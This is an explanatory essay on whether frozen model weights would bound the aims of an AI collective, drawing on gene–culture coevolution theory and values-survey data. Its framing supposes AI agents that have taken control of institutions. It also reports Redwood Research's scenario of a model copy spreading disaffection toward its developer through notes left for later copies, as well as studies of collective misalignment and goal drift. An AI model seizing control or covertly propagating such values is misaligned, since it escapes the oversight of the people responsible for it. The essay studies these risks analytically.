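# Human genes, cultural values and how far frozen weights would bound an AI collective's aims

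## What is being compared?

Suppose that AI agents have taken control of the world's institutions and that nobody retrains them afterwards. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. These agents are many copies of one or a few models. As they work, they write notes, plans, code and messages that other copies later read. The models' weights, which are the numbers set by training, don't change. Would the agents' aims also stay the same?

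Humanity offers one way to approach the question, because it is the best-documented group whose members start life much alike and then learn from one another. Human values differ widely between societies and have changed within centuries, while the human genome has changed little. If a nearly constant genome let values vary that much, perhaps constant model weights would let an AI collective's aims vary to a similar degree. The comparison needs some vocabulary from both evolutionary anthropology and machine learning.

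### Genome and culture

A person's genome is the full set of DNA they inherit from their parents. It guides how the body and brain develop, and it stays almost the same for life. Researchers on cultural evolution define culture as information that affects behaviour and that people learn from other members of their group. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give nearly this definition in *Machine culture*. Culture includes recipes and boat designs, as well as values (what is worth having) and norms (what one may or may not do to get it).

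Like genes, culture varies, passes from one individual to another, and changes as some variants gain more adopters than others. Brinkmann and colleagues report general agreement on this, but continuing debate over how far to take the analogy with genetic evolution.

Gene–culture coevolution, also known as dual inheritance, is the theory that genes and culture are two inheritance systems, each of which changes the conditions under which the other evolves. Milk is the standard example. Until roughly 7,500 years ago, human bodies stopped making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, soon after weaning. Then some peoples in northern Europe and Africa took up cattle herding, a cultural practice that gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk. Gene variants that keep lactase production going spread among the herders. Genes also influence culture. For example, an inborn liking for sugar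 and fat affects which food customs catch on. Researchers in the field disagree about how tightly genes constrain culture, a constraint the biologist E. O. Wilson called a leash.

According to Nautilus, Waring and Wood argue that a person's survival now depends more on group-level cultural systems, such as hospitals and schools, than on individual genetics. Their claim is about survival, though, and a society could rely on culture for its medicine while genes still shaped its members' values.

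### Weights, context and memory

A language model is a network of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights are random at first, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful. After training, according to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), they hold broad statistical regularities, knowledge of the world and habits of reasoning, and a single set of weights has to serve millions of users. Weights are frozen when no further training alters them. Praising a chatbot during a conversation doesn't change its weights, because that isn't training.

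Context is the text a model reads when it produces an output, such as its instructions, the conversation so far, messages from other agents and notes it has looked up. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes a model's behaviour as π<sub>θ</sub>(· | c), the probability of each possible action given the weights θ and the context c. The probabilities can change when c changes even if θ is fixed, so freezing a model's weights does not freeze its behaviour.

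In this kind of adaptation, called in-context learning, material in the context changes what a model does without any training. The effect can be large. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks, such as repairing one code library or querying one database. When nothing carried over from one task to the next, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. With records of its earlier attempts in its context, it reached 49.4% under the best version of this method. Training the weights as well raised this only to 51.6%. The experiment measured skill and did not test whether the model's aims changed.

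Context normally lasts for one session. Persistent memory extends it by letting agents write records and read them back later, so experience lasts without changing the weights. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare this with keeping a diary. Someone who writes a lesson down can use it only when they consult the page, unless they have also absorbed it. An agent with a full diary still begins each session with its original weights, which they write as θ<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub>. Where this memory is kept matters a good deal for a group. Because it sits outside the model, as *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out, people can inspect it, edit it and transfer it from one agent to another.

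Agents in actual use in 2026 normally run on frozen weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that learns by rewriting its own library of skills, states that most language-model agents run as frozen models because continual retraining costs too much and is too complex. Xu and colleagues likewise describe external storage as the operational default. There are exceptions. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, collects signals from users' interactions with its model, uses them to adjust all the weights, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a model that can adjust its own weights, which its developers tested by giving it a broken version of itself to repair. The scenario stipulates that the weights stay frozen.

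### From one agent to a collective

An AI collective is many running copies of one or a few models that exchange text and share records. Such a group can learn something that no single member stores. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes populations of 50 agents that influenced one another's opinions. The experimenters added agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. When they had added enough of these agents, the rest kept the opinion those agents had pushed, although no agent had a memory of its own and no weights had changed. The other agents' current opinions were enough to keep each agent from changing its own.

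Values can also spread between copies of a model through written records, though more slowly. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* counts shared codebases and chat workspaces as long-term memory, alongside purpose-built memory banks. In its example, one copy of a model dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a striking note for later copies. Those that read the note become more inclined to care about the issue and to write notes of their own, so a rare disposition could become common. The author, who works on AI safety, calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear real case.

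Hallgren (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cognitive Tools in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, applies dual inheritance directly to AI agents. He imagines agents that pass one another useful tools and conventions for using them, and he treats the spread of these as cultural evolution. His paper is a theoretical framework without experiments, but it suggests that "culture" in a population of programs would be whatever the agents pick up from one another's text and tools, as opposed to what every copy has from its weights.

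### The argument

In the inference from human history to the AI scenario, "substrate" means what each member of a group has before it learns anything from the others.

1. Over the past several thousand years the human genome has barely changed.
2. Over the same period human values have changed widely, and they still differ widely between societies.
3. So a fixed substrate bounds a group's values only loosely.
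4. Weights stand to an AI collective as the genome stands to humanity.
5. So frozen weights would bound an AI collective's aims only loosely.

The first two statements are claims about history and biology. The third generalises from them, though they cover only one species. The fourth is the analogy itself, which some people who build agents accept. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), for example, describes the pretrained layer of a model as "closest to an inherited biological endowment". Others would reject the fourth statement because they would liken trained weights to an educated adult mind, which has already taken in a culture.

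Another argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on human history. Westover and Khandelwal discuss an "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", according to which an AI system that starts out aligned with the aims its designers specified will generally become misaligned after enough successive changes to its weights or memory. The support comes from thermodynamics, where random motion tends to undo very particular states, such as a warm pot in a cold room. That argument would apply to any sufficiently chaotic change, whereas the argument from the genome depends on what happened to one species.

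### Three meanings of "bound"

Both conclusions of the numbered argument contain the words "bounds" and "loosely", and these can mean at least three things.

The *reachable range* is the set of values a group could hold, given its genome or weights. The *long-run distribution* is how often the group would hold each value after transmission has gone on long enough that its starting values no longer matter. The *rate of drift* is how fast the group moves from its starting values towards that distribution.

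Suppose shoppers can leave a trolley anywhere in a large walled car park that slopes very slightly towards one corner. Its reachable range is wide. But it rolls a little each time someone lets go, and after some months the attendant finds it near the low corner almost every morning, so its long-run distribution is narrow. Its rate of drift is slow, since it may move only a few metres in an afternoon. The slope looks like a loose bound if we consider only where the trolley can stand, but a tight one if we consider where it is usually found.

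A toy model with invented numbers shows the same thing more exactly. Suppose a group holds either value A or value B. Each generation, it switches from A to B with probability *a*, and from B to A with probability *b*. If both probabilities are above zero, the group can reach both values. In the long run it holds B for a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time, whichever value it started with. Each generation multiplies the gap between the group's current chance of holding B and that long-run fraction by 1 − *a* − *b*.

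If *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.0001, the range is as wide as it can be, since the group can hold either value. The long-run distribution is very tight, because the group holds B about 99% of the time. Yet a group that starts at A needs about 70 generations before it has an even chance of holding B. If both probabilities are 0.3 instead, the range is the same, but the starting value has almost no effect after five generations, and the group is equally likely to hold either value in the long run.

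A tight long-run distribution does not mean that a group will stay where it started, either. The trolley may begin the month at the top of the slope and roll down. If frozen weights pulled an AI collective strongly towards some set of aims, people would still need to know whether it had started with those aims.

### Aims, and what can pass for them

Value drift is a change over time in the aims that guide an agent's or a group's choices. "Aims" here means what those choices consistently favour, with no claim about inner experience. Many other things change in long-running agents, and some of those changes look much like value drift from the outside.

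A collective that runs a city's water supply and aims to keep the water safe could change its style, beliefs or tactics without changing that aim. Over the years, its reports might grow terser, it might come to believe that some chemical is harmful, or it might replace chlorine with ultraviolet light. Its aims would have changed if it began to accept unsafe water to save money, when it knew the risk and nobody had told it to economise.

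Style is the easiest of these to change. Tallam tested an agent whose self-description told it to be careful and alert to uncertainty. He rewrote the description to favour concise, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under the new version, and then restored the old description but kept the memories. The agent's score for a concise, decisive manner was 2.0 before the edit, 7.0 after it and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The test used five tasks, one small model and another model as the judge. The agent also became readier to act without more information, so the change went beyond style and the categories overlap, but nobody had shown that the agent had gained a new aim.

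Memory can disturb tactics in much the same way. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories led agents to choose worse settings for their software tools than they chose with no memory, in every model the researchers tested. Stored records can also go wrong while the agent's aim stays fixed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes memory drift, in which an agent's stored knowledge departs from the truth, from goal drift, in which its behaviour shifts away from its original instructions. In the paper's example of memory drift, an agent exaggerates a user's mild preference more each time it rewrites its summary, until it does something the user never wanted. This agent may have been trying to please the user throughout. One check is to give it the correct record and see whether it returns to its old choices, which would show that the fault was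 in its beliefs.

Telling aims from tactics takes a different kind of test, because an agent can spend a long time pursuing one thing for the sake of another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a literature review, which serves the true goal of completing a research project, and warns that an agent could mistake the one for the other. In the paper's main experiment, an agent manages a stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, in a market where no company is both profitable and low-emission, so it must choose between the two goals with every unit of money it invests. The drift score is 0 when all the money goes to the assigned goal and 1 when all of it goes to the rival. But this score still measures departure from a goal given as an instruction in the agent's context. An aim that training had put into the weights could behave differently,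 and an unsupervised AI collective might have aims of both kinds.

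## How do theories of gene–culture coevolution say genes limit culture?

In *On Human Nature* (1978), E. O. Wilson wrote that "the genes hold culture on a leash". He added that the leash was very long but would inevitably constrain values "in accordance with their effects on the human gene pool". The philosopher Holmes Rolston quotes this passage in *Genes and the Adapted Mind*, published by Metanexus, and objects that microscopic genes cannot hold leashes. He argues that nobody can tell whether the image is science or poetry until somebody explains what it means.

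On a plain reading, the passage is about reproduction. If a value leads people to raise fewer children, fewer people will eventually carry their genes, and perhaps fewer will hold their values. Critics had complained that Wilson's work on human behaviour ignored culture. In 1981 he and Charles Lumsden, a research fellow at Harvard, responded with *Genes, Mind and Culture*, a book about how genes and customs are linked.

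### Epigenetic rules

Lumsden and Wilson called their mechanism "epigenetic rules", meaning inherited regularities in how the mind develops that make some choices more likely than others. These rules may affect what people notice, which memories they recall most easily or which emotion a situation arouses. Wilson gave two examples in a BBC radio discussion named after the book *Genes, Mind and Culture* and printed under the same title (Maddox, Wilson and colleagues, 1984).

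Theories of gene–culture coevolution have used incest avoidance and colour words as examples of how genes limit culture. Children who live closely together during their first six years tend not to become sexual partners when they grow up. Since such children are usually siblings, most people avoid incest between brother and sister, and so do most cultures. Colour words follow the way people see colour. Wavelengths of light vary continuously, but cells in the eye and brain divide them into blue, green, yellow and red. When anthropologists asked speakers of twenty languages to place their colour words on a chart, the words clustered near the middle of those four regions. In New Guinea, researchers taught made-up colour words to people who had few of their own. Words for colours that straddled two regions took twice as long to learn, and people remembered them less well.

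Wilson wanted three measurements to link individual minds to whole societies. Psychologists would measure how often a person switches from one option to another at each decision, and how that rate changes with what other people have chosen. Ethnographers would count how many societies have 10% of people preferring an option, how many have 20%, and so on. Wilson called this distribution the ethnographic curve, and he claimed that in simple cases one could predict it from the switching rates.

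This resembles the earlier toy model of values A and B, except that people in Lumsden and Wilson's theory also respond to one another, which can greatly amplify the effect of a slight bias. In both cases, the inborn bias makes some options rare but rules none out. So an epigenetic rule mainly limits the long-run distribution of values, and may barely limit which values are reachable.

Lumsden and Wilson also described an effect in the other direction. If a rule leads people to choices that help them survive and have children, the genes behind it become more common. They estimated that some genetic change in the human mind could happen within thirty or forty generations, or about a thousand years, and called this the "thousand year rule".

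### How much do the rules rule out?

Anthony Quinton, a philosopher on the BBC panel, noticed that epigenetic rules could have any strength, from nearly universal rules to slight leanings. The book held that even perfect indifference between two options must have a genetic basis. Quinton thought this made the theory impossible to refute. He said that by the same reasoning, the police determine the writing of nature poetry, because they do nothing to stop it.

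John Turner, a geneticist, wanted the theory to predict when a cultural difference would be genetic and when it would not. His example was that visitors come to the front door in the south of England and to the back door in the north. Wilson answered that his theory could attribute such a difference to genes only if someone first showed substantial genetic variation in a strongly biasing rule. He also said that the models did not need genetic variation, since a bias that everyone shares would still make some patterns of culture more common than others.

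The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould considered how strong the shared biases are when he reviewed *Promethean Fire*, Lumsden and Wilson's popular account of the theory, in The New York Review of Books in June 1983. Lumsden and Wilson listed seven universals: avoidance of brother–sister incest, colour words, babies' liking for face-like patterns, babies' liking for sugar, shared facial expressions, young children's anxiety around strangers, and phobias of things such as snakes. Gould accepted all seven but objected that they determine very little about how a society lives. He thought a taut one-foot leash, which would fix particular institutions, differed in kind from a loose cord, which would leave a broad range of them open.

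Only one of the seven, incest avoidance, is close to being a norm, so the list is weak evidence about values in particular. Wilson conceded to the panel that the early models probably applied to a few of the simplest cases, where the bias is strong. He expected cultures to be extremely diverse and hard to predict where people are nearly indifferent between options and keep inventing new ones. He also accepted that religious feeling or a group's decision could override a strong personal inclination.

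Gould also questioned how much natural selection can explain. He argued that a large brain can do far more than whatever first made it useful, just as a computer bought to issue paychecks can also calculate pi to 10,000 places. For instance, a large brain lets people know that they will die. This knowledge has affected religion and kingship, but nobody supposes that brains grew in order to provide it. If Gould is right, what selection favoured would be a poor guide to what people can come to value.

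John Bowker, the panel's scholar of religion, did not dispute that genes hold culture on a leash, but he thought that other things constrain it too. Parliaments and museums, for example, process information under constraints of their own. So when a custom turns up in nearly every society, the cause may be an inborn bias, or it may be a practical problem that every society faces.

### The dog on the leash

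Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd developed dual inheritance theory in a 1985 book. They agree that genes affect culture but give culture much more independence than Wilson did. Richerson has often replied to Wilson's claim that genes hold culture on a leash by saying there is "a pretty big dog on the other end", according to ProSocial World's *A Socio Cultural Anthropologist Makes Dual Inheritance Theory Come to Life*.

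In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson explain where culture gets its strength. Their main example is the kayak. Arctic hunters needed a boat that was fast, seaworthy and light, and some of their kayaks weighed less than 15 kilograms. No single person could have designed one from scratch, and no gene encodes the design. Each generation copied the boats it knew and changed them a little, and good designs built up over many lifetimes.

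This works only if people are fairly credulous. A young hunter can try one or two changes to his father's design, but he can't test the whole boat against all the alternatives, so he has to take most of it on trust. The same trust leads people to adopt harmful beliefs. Any detector for bad ideas that natural selection could give people would be crude, because it would have to work for kayaks, canoes, marriage rules and whatever else they might learn. Bitterness, for example, is only a rough guide to poison, because many poisons don't taste bitter, and acorns are bitter but become edible after cooking.

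People copy others more when they can't easily try a practice out and see the result. Boyd and Richerson count whom to marry, how many husbands to have, and how to divide one's devotion between work and family among the hard questions. These are largely questions of value, so on their account genes should limit values less tightly than, say, knots. Once people copy a practice with little change, it behaves like something inherited, and it can spread even if it leads its followers to have fewer children. Teachers and friends pass on a great deal of culture, and their ideas can spread even if they have no descendants.

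Boyd and Richerson still give inborn tastes a role. They write that without a dislike of bitterness and many similar preferences, culture would become completely disconnected from genetic evolution and would bring none of its usual benefits.

Some evolutionary psychologists, by contrast, give inborn mental structure a larger role in culture. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer studied the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon, who believe in malevolent ghosts. Once a Fang child learns that ghosts have minds, the child doesn't need to be taught that ghosts can see or want things, because every human mind infers this. Californians who believe in angels make much the same inferences about them. On this view, two cultures can look very different and still share most of their content.

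Leda Cosmides and John Tooby go further by imagining identical jukeboxes, each with a program that picks a record according to local conditions. All the jukeboxes in Brazil play one tune and all those in England play another, even though no information passes between them. If much of human variety is like this, a fixed inheritance allows behaviour to differ between places but determines in advance which behaviour each set of local conditions produces. Genes would then limit culture more tightly than the variety alone suggests. Language models could show the same pattern, since their outputs vary with context before any culture has formed.

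The anthropologist William Irons complains that nobody has tested the dual-inheritance models enough. In *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution* (2009), he reviews Richerson and Boyd's later book *Not by Genes Alone* and finds interesting theories, supported mostly by hypothetical cases and by data that other people collected for other purposes. He is unpersuaded by Richerson and Boyd's claim that belief in witchcraft generally harms those who hold it. They cite the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed so many supposed witches that the group nearly died out. Irons replies that this is one small group, and that elsewhere people may use accusations as a weapon, which harms the victim but can help the accuser and his relatives get power and resources. In that case, the belief serves its holders' genetic interests.

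Irons also mentions a finding by Lee Cronk about the Mukogodo, who say they favour sons but in practice favour daughters. A society's professed values can differ from the ones it acts on, so anyone who uses human history to measure how far values have moved has to decide which to count. Irons doubts that any of his criticisms will prove fatal to the theory, and he wants research designed to test it.

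In a later review, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) found much more evidence that culture had altered genes, for instance by favouring larger brains, than that genes had limited culture. Their best example of a genetic limit is a period of nearly two million years during which early stone tools hardly changed, probably because their makers' brains could not support anything better. They found few other examples. They conclude that if genes do hold culture on a leash, culture is "dragging them straight off the trail". But most of their examples concern bodies, tools and medicine rather than values.

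### The snerdwumps

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers asked whether general principles could settle how strongly biology constrains culture, and set out the reasoning on each side. The argument for weak constraint assumes that biological limits on culture are too weak to matter, and concludes that models of genetic evolution can explain little about why human behaviour varies. The argument for strong constraint is that if learning from others tended to make people leave fewer offspring, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture. On this view, behaviour should generally help people to survive and reproduce, whether or not they learned it from others.

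Both sides offered their premises as general truths about culture or evolution. A single counterexample, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute such a premise if it obeys the known rules of natural selection, so Rogers invented a species called the snerdwump.

Snerdwumps live in an environment with two possible states and have two possible behaviours, one suited to each state. A snerdwump's fitness, its expected success in leaving offspring, is *w* + *b* if its behaviour fits the environment and *w* − *b* if it doesn't. In each generation, something disturbs the environment with probability *u*, after which the environment is equally likely to be in either state.

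Some snerdwumps find out for themselves which behaviour is right. They always succeed, but the effort uses up a fraction *c* of the benefit *b*, so their fitness is

*w* + *b*(1 − *c*).

Others copy a random member of the previous generation. Copying uses up a smaller fraction, *s*. Its drawback is that the information may be out of date, since the snerdwump that a copier copies may itself have been a copier. If a proportion *p* of the population copies, the chance that a copier's information is exactly τ generations old is *p*<sup>τ−1</sup>(1 − *p*), and the chance that nothing has disturbed the environment since then is (1 − *u*)<sup>τ</sup>. After a disturbance, old information is no better than a coin toss. Adding up the benefit over all possible ages gives a copier a fitness of

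*w* + *b*(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)/(1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

When copiers are rare, their information is up to date and easy to get, so they do better than the snerdwumps that find things out for themselves, and natural selection makes copying more common. As copiers multiply, fewer snerdwumps check the environment, and the copied information becomes more out of date. Copying stops spreading when both kinds of snerdwump are equally fit. At that point, the average snerdwump is no fitter than its ancestors were before any of them copied. Selection has produced a culture that doesn't benefit the species, which contradicts the idea that an evolved capacity for culture must be beneficial.

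Rogers then asked how well an observer could predict behaviour while ignoring culture altogether. Such an observer would expect every snerdwump to do what suits the present environment. The correlation *r* between behaviour and environment measures how nearly this is true, and at the balance point it is

*r* = (1 − *c*)/((1 − *u*)(1 − *s*)).

This holds whenever copying can spread, which requires (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) > 1 − *c*. The numerator of the fraction is the share of the benefit that a snerdwump keeps when it learns for itself, and the denominator is the share it would get by copying one that had learned a generation earlier. Squaring *r* gives the proportion of the variance in behaviour that genetic reasoning alone would explain.

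The first row below uses the values from Rogers's graph, *c* = 0.9, *s* = 0 and *u* = 0.8. The other rows use the same formulas with different values and keep *s* = 0.

| Cost of finding out (*c*) | Disturbance (*u*) | Copiers | Behaviour that fits | *r* | Variance explained (*r*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 56% | 75% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 55% | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 53% | 97% | 0.95 | 90% |

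The environment is calmer in the second row than in the first, which makes old information more reliable for any given number of copiers. But that gives copiers an advantage, so they multiply until the advantage has gone, and they end up no more accurate than in the first row. Finding out takes so much effort in both rows that copiers need to be right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, to do as well as snerdwumps that check. In the first row 44% of snerdwumps still check, and in the second only about one in 900 do.

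In the third row, checking carries only a small penalty, so nearly half the population does it and behaviour stays close to what selection alone would favour. Neither premise therefore holds in general. Rogers concludes that biological constraints can be negligible or fundamental, and that anyone who takes either extreme position about humans needs to point to a particular feature of human culture. This conclusion doesn't require snerdwumps to be realistic.

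Rogers is more cautious about applying the formula to people. It fits some of what anthropologists know about foraging. The Aché of Paraguay choose which foods to pursue roughly as a simple evolutionary model predicts, and he suggests that the food supply changes too fast for tradition to be much use. But hunting techniques are hard to discover alone and slow to go out of date, so he would expect genetic reasoning to explain them badly. Many values seem more like hunting techniques, since a person can hardly test a code of honour by trial and error.

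But Rogers warns that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, because it assumes that the benefit of a behaviour doesn't depend on how many others do it. Norms often violate that assumption. Keeping promises is beneficial in a society where other people keep theirs, but may not be elsewhere. So the percentages in the table don't estimate how tightly genes constrain human values, let alone how tightly weights would constrain an AI collective's.

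### Two constraints in one leash

Wilson's image of a leash combines two constraints that can operate separately. One is natural selection on the people who carry a culture. If they die early or have few children, then over generations the culture loses members and their genes become rarer. The other is inborn bias, a leaning that each learner's genome gives them before they see any evidence. It acts every time they learn something. Wilson's 1978 sentence about the gene pool describes selection. The epigenetic rules of 1981 are inborn biases, although he and Lumsden thought that selection had produced them.

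Rogers's snerdwumps have only one of these. They copy at random and have no inborn liking for either behaviour, so *r* comes entirely from selection, which keeps adjusting the number of copiers. *r* always stays above zero while their genes can evolve. If their genes froze when every snerdwump was a copier, nobody would check the environment, no checkers could evolve again, and *r* would fall to zero.

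The Shakers show how the two constraints differ among people. They were a celibate Christian sect in the United States, and Boyd and Richerson mention them as one that failed to recruit. Sexual desire is among the strongest and most widespread inborn biases, but it did not stop people from becoming Shakers. Wilson may have had this kind of override in mind when he spoke of religious feeling. The bias may well have kept their numbers down, but people were still able to value celibacy, and whole communities lived by it.

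Celibacy cut off the supply of members by birth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sect loses 3% of its members each year to death and departure and gains 30 converts. It will settle at 1,000 members. If the converts stop coming, half the members will be gone in 23 years. This can happen even if the members do not differ genetically from their neighbours. Celibacy can still persist, as it has for many centuries in Catholic monasteries, which recruit other people's children. Selection on the people who hold a value limits that value only to the extent that it depends on their own children to continue.

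Low fertility is a harder case because it involves whole nations. In many countries people now have too few children to replace themselves, even though they could afford more than their ancestors could. Waring and Wood count reduced fertility among the outcomes of cultural evolution that can be bad for an individual's genes. Richerson and Boyd also treat it as a product of culture that goes against genetic interests. Irons agrees that it is bad for the genes, but he thinks a mismatch explains it at least as well. On this account, evolved desires that once led to large families no longer do so because people's surroundings have changed. For example, the desire for sex used to result in children, but contraception now lets people have sex without conceiving.

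The disagreement is about whether people's aims changed. If people have few children because they admire and copy others who have few, culture has given them a new value. If the mismatch account is right, they may want much the same things as their great-grandparents, and only the results are different. Both explanations could be true. Either way, inborn bias has not kept birth rates up, and a nearly constant genome has produced very different outcomes.

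Selection might still pull birth rates back up, because family size affects fitness more directly than almost anything else, so any inherited inclination towards larger families should become more common. But low fertility is only a few generations old in most places, which has given selection little time to act. Turner used seat belts to illustrate the problem. If people had two thousand years in which to choose whether to wear them, he said, the choice would probably affect their genes. But the choice had existed for only about twenty years and would soon disappear, because nearly everyone would wear one. He regarded the thousand-year rule as the fastest pace that Lumsden and Wilson's model allowed. Wilson agreed that having a choice slows genetic evolution, by a factor of three or four in their models, but he thought most people assumed a larger effect. In a passage that Bowker read out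 from their book, Lumsden and Wilson claim only that no badly fitting culture will "persist indefinitely", without saying how long it could last.

An AI collective on frozen weights has inborn bias but no selection of this sort. Each new copy gets the same weights, whatever the earlier copies valued. If the agents' shared notes turned them towards an aim as damaging to its holders as celibacy was to the Shakers, the next copy would still start with the same weights and read the same notes. Groups of agents might compete for computing power, which would be selection among cultures, but it would not change the weights. Selection also could not correct the agents' credulity. According to Boyd and Richerson, selection among humans balances the benefits of copying against the risk of picking up bad ideas, but in a frozen model that balance stays where training left it.

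Waring and Wood argue that, over the long run, human culture changed the genes that had limited it. This loosened the genetic leash on culture. An AI culture could not change frozen weights, so any biases in them would be just as strong in every new copy, however much time had passed.

For this reason, the last few centuries of human history are a better comparison than the last hundred thousand years. Selection had little time to change people's genes in those centuries, so human values changed while inborn biases stayed almost the same.

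## How far have human values varied?

In 1700 slavery was legal in most of the world, and few people in power thought it should end. Even the Quakers, a Protestant group that later led much of the campaign against it, included many slaveholders. In 1776 their yearly meeting in Philadelphia barred members from owning slaves. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law ending slavery in most of its empire. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, Brazil in 1888, and Mauritania, usually counted as the last country to do so, in 1981. Forced labour still exists, but hardly any government now defends a right to own people.

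English law on sex between men also reversed. In 1533 Parliament set the death penalty for sodomy, and England hanged two men for it as late as 1835. Parliament replaced the death penalty with prison in 1861. In 1967 it legalised sex in private between men over 21, and in 2014 the first same-sex couples married in England and Wales. Other countries have moved the opposite way. Uganda introduced the death penalty for some homosexual acts in 2023.

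Laws are an imperfect record of values, though. Brazil closed its slave trade in 1850, after the British navy had begun seizing slave ships in Brazilian waters, so the closure is weak evidence of what Brazilians thought was right. Factual beliefs changed too. Some slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved were better off that way, and if abolition came partly because fewer people believed this, aims changed less than the law did. But people also disagreed about whose suffering mattered, which is a difference in aims. Surveys are closer to a record of values, because respondents say directly what they approve of.

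### Forty years of surveys

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morals since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, up to 2022, to test whether values in different countries are becoming more alike. They picked the 40 questions about values asked in all seven rounds and put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. For each question and round, they calculated the standard deviation of the countries' average answers to measure how much countries differed.

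The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. The average increase was small, about 0.004 per round, or roughly 0.024 between the first round and the seventh. On a few questions the increase was large: 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The seven questions with the greatest divergence all concern how far individuals may depart from their group's expectations.

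The table gives some of the national averages Jackson and Medvedev report. The figures on homosexuality run from 2000 to about 2020, and the others from each country's first survey to its latest.

| Question | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who name obedience as an important quality in children | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| How justifiable divorce is (0 to 1) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
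| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| How justifiable homosexuality is (0 to 1) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Australia and Pakistan diverged on obedience by moving in opposite directions. Canada and Hong Kong diverged on homosexuality even though both became more accepting of it, because Canada moved faster and the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

More varied countries may have joined the survey over time, which would widen the spread even if no country had changed. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the test on 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly in the 2010s. So the divergence seems real, but it has slowed. Jackson and Medvedev add that 40 questions don't cover every value, and that the pattern may be peculiar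 to the decades around and after the end of the Cold War.

In the earlier toy model of values A and B, two groups with the same switching probabilities become more alike each generation, wherever they start. But Australia and Pakistan became less alike in their views on obedience. Perhaps shared inborn biases are weak on such questions, or the same biases produce different values in different circumstances.

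Circumstances do seem to matter. Countries with similar income per person held similar values throughout the period, and in the latest round similar income predicted similar values better than distance or religion did. This is what we would expect from Cosmides and Tooby's jukebox analogy, in which identical machines play different records under different conditions. But wealth can't be the only condition that matters. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000, and their views on homosexuality still moved apart. Other circumstances differed, including Hong Kong's transfer from British to Chinese rule in 1997.

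Some parts of culture change much more slowly than these survey answers. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2014) cites an analysis of Tupi-speaking peoples in South America that found fewer than five changes in ten thousand years in several areas of their culture. Attitudes to violence can also last. *Culture Is Essential*, by Richerson and Boyd, describes the American South, where visitors wrote about duels and feuds from the eighteenth century onward and where homicide is still more common than in the North. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attribute this to a culture of honour. By contrast, Canada's average answer on homosexuality moved by a quarter of the scale in twenty years. Human history therefore gives no single rate of drift that we could apply to another kind of group.

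### Differences between groups and within them

National averages leave out how much people disagree with their own neighbours. Plenty of Australians value obedience, and plenty of Pakistanis don't mention it. To compare the two kinds of difference, researchers have borrowed a measure from genetics called *F*<sub>ST</sub>, the share of all the variation that lies between groups:

*F*<sub>ST</sub> = variation between groups / total variation.

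Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us* explains *F*<sub>ST</sub> with eye colour. If everyone in one population has blue eyes and everyone in another has brown eyes, all the variation lies between the populations and *F*<sub>ST</sub> is 1. If both have the same mix of colours, it is 0. Cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub> applies the same calculation to survey answers, with questions in place of genes.

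To calculate *F*<sub>ST</sub> for the obedience figures, we can treat Australia and Pakistan as two groups of equal size. For a yes-or-no question, the total variation is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people across both groups who answer yes. The variation between the groups is the square of half the gap between their shares. In the latest surveys, *p* is 0.335, so the total variation is 0.223. Half the gap is 0.155, and its square is 0.024. Dividing 0.024 by 0.223 gives an *F*<sub>ST</sub> of about 0.11, up from about 0.005 when the two countries first took part. Even with a gap of 31 percentage points, nearly nine-tenths of the variation is between people in the same country.

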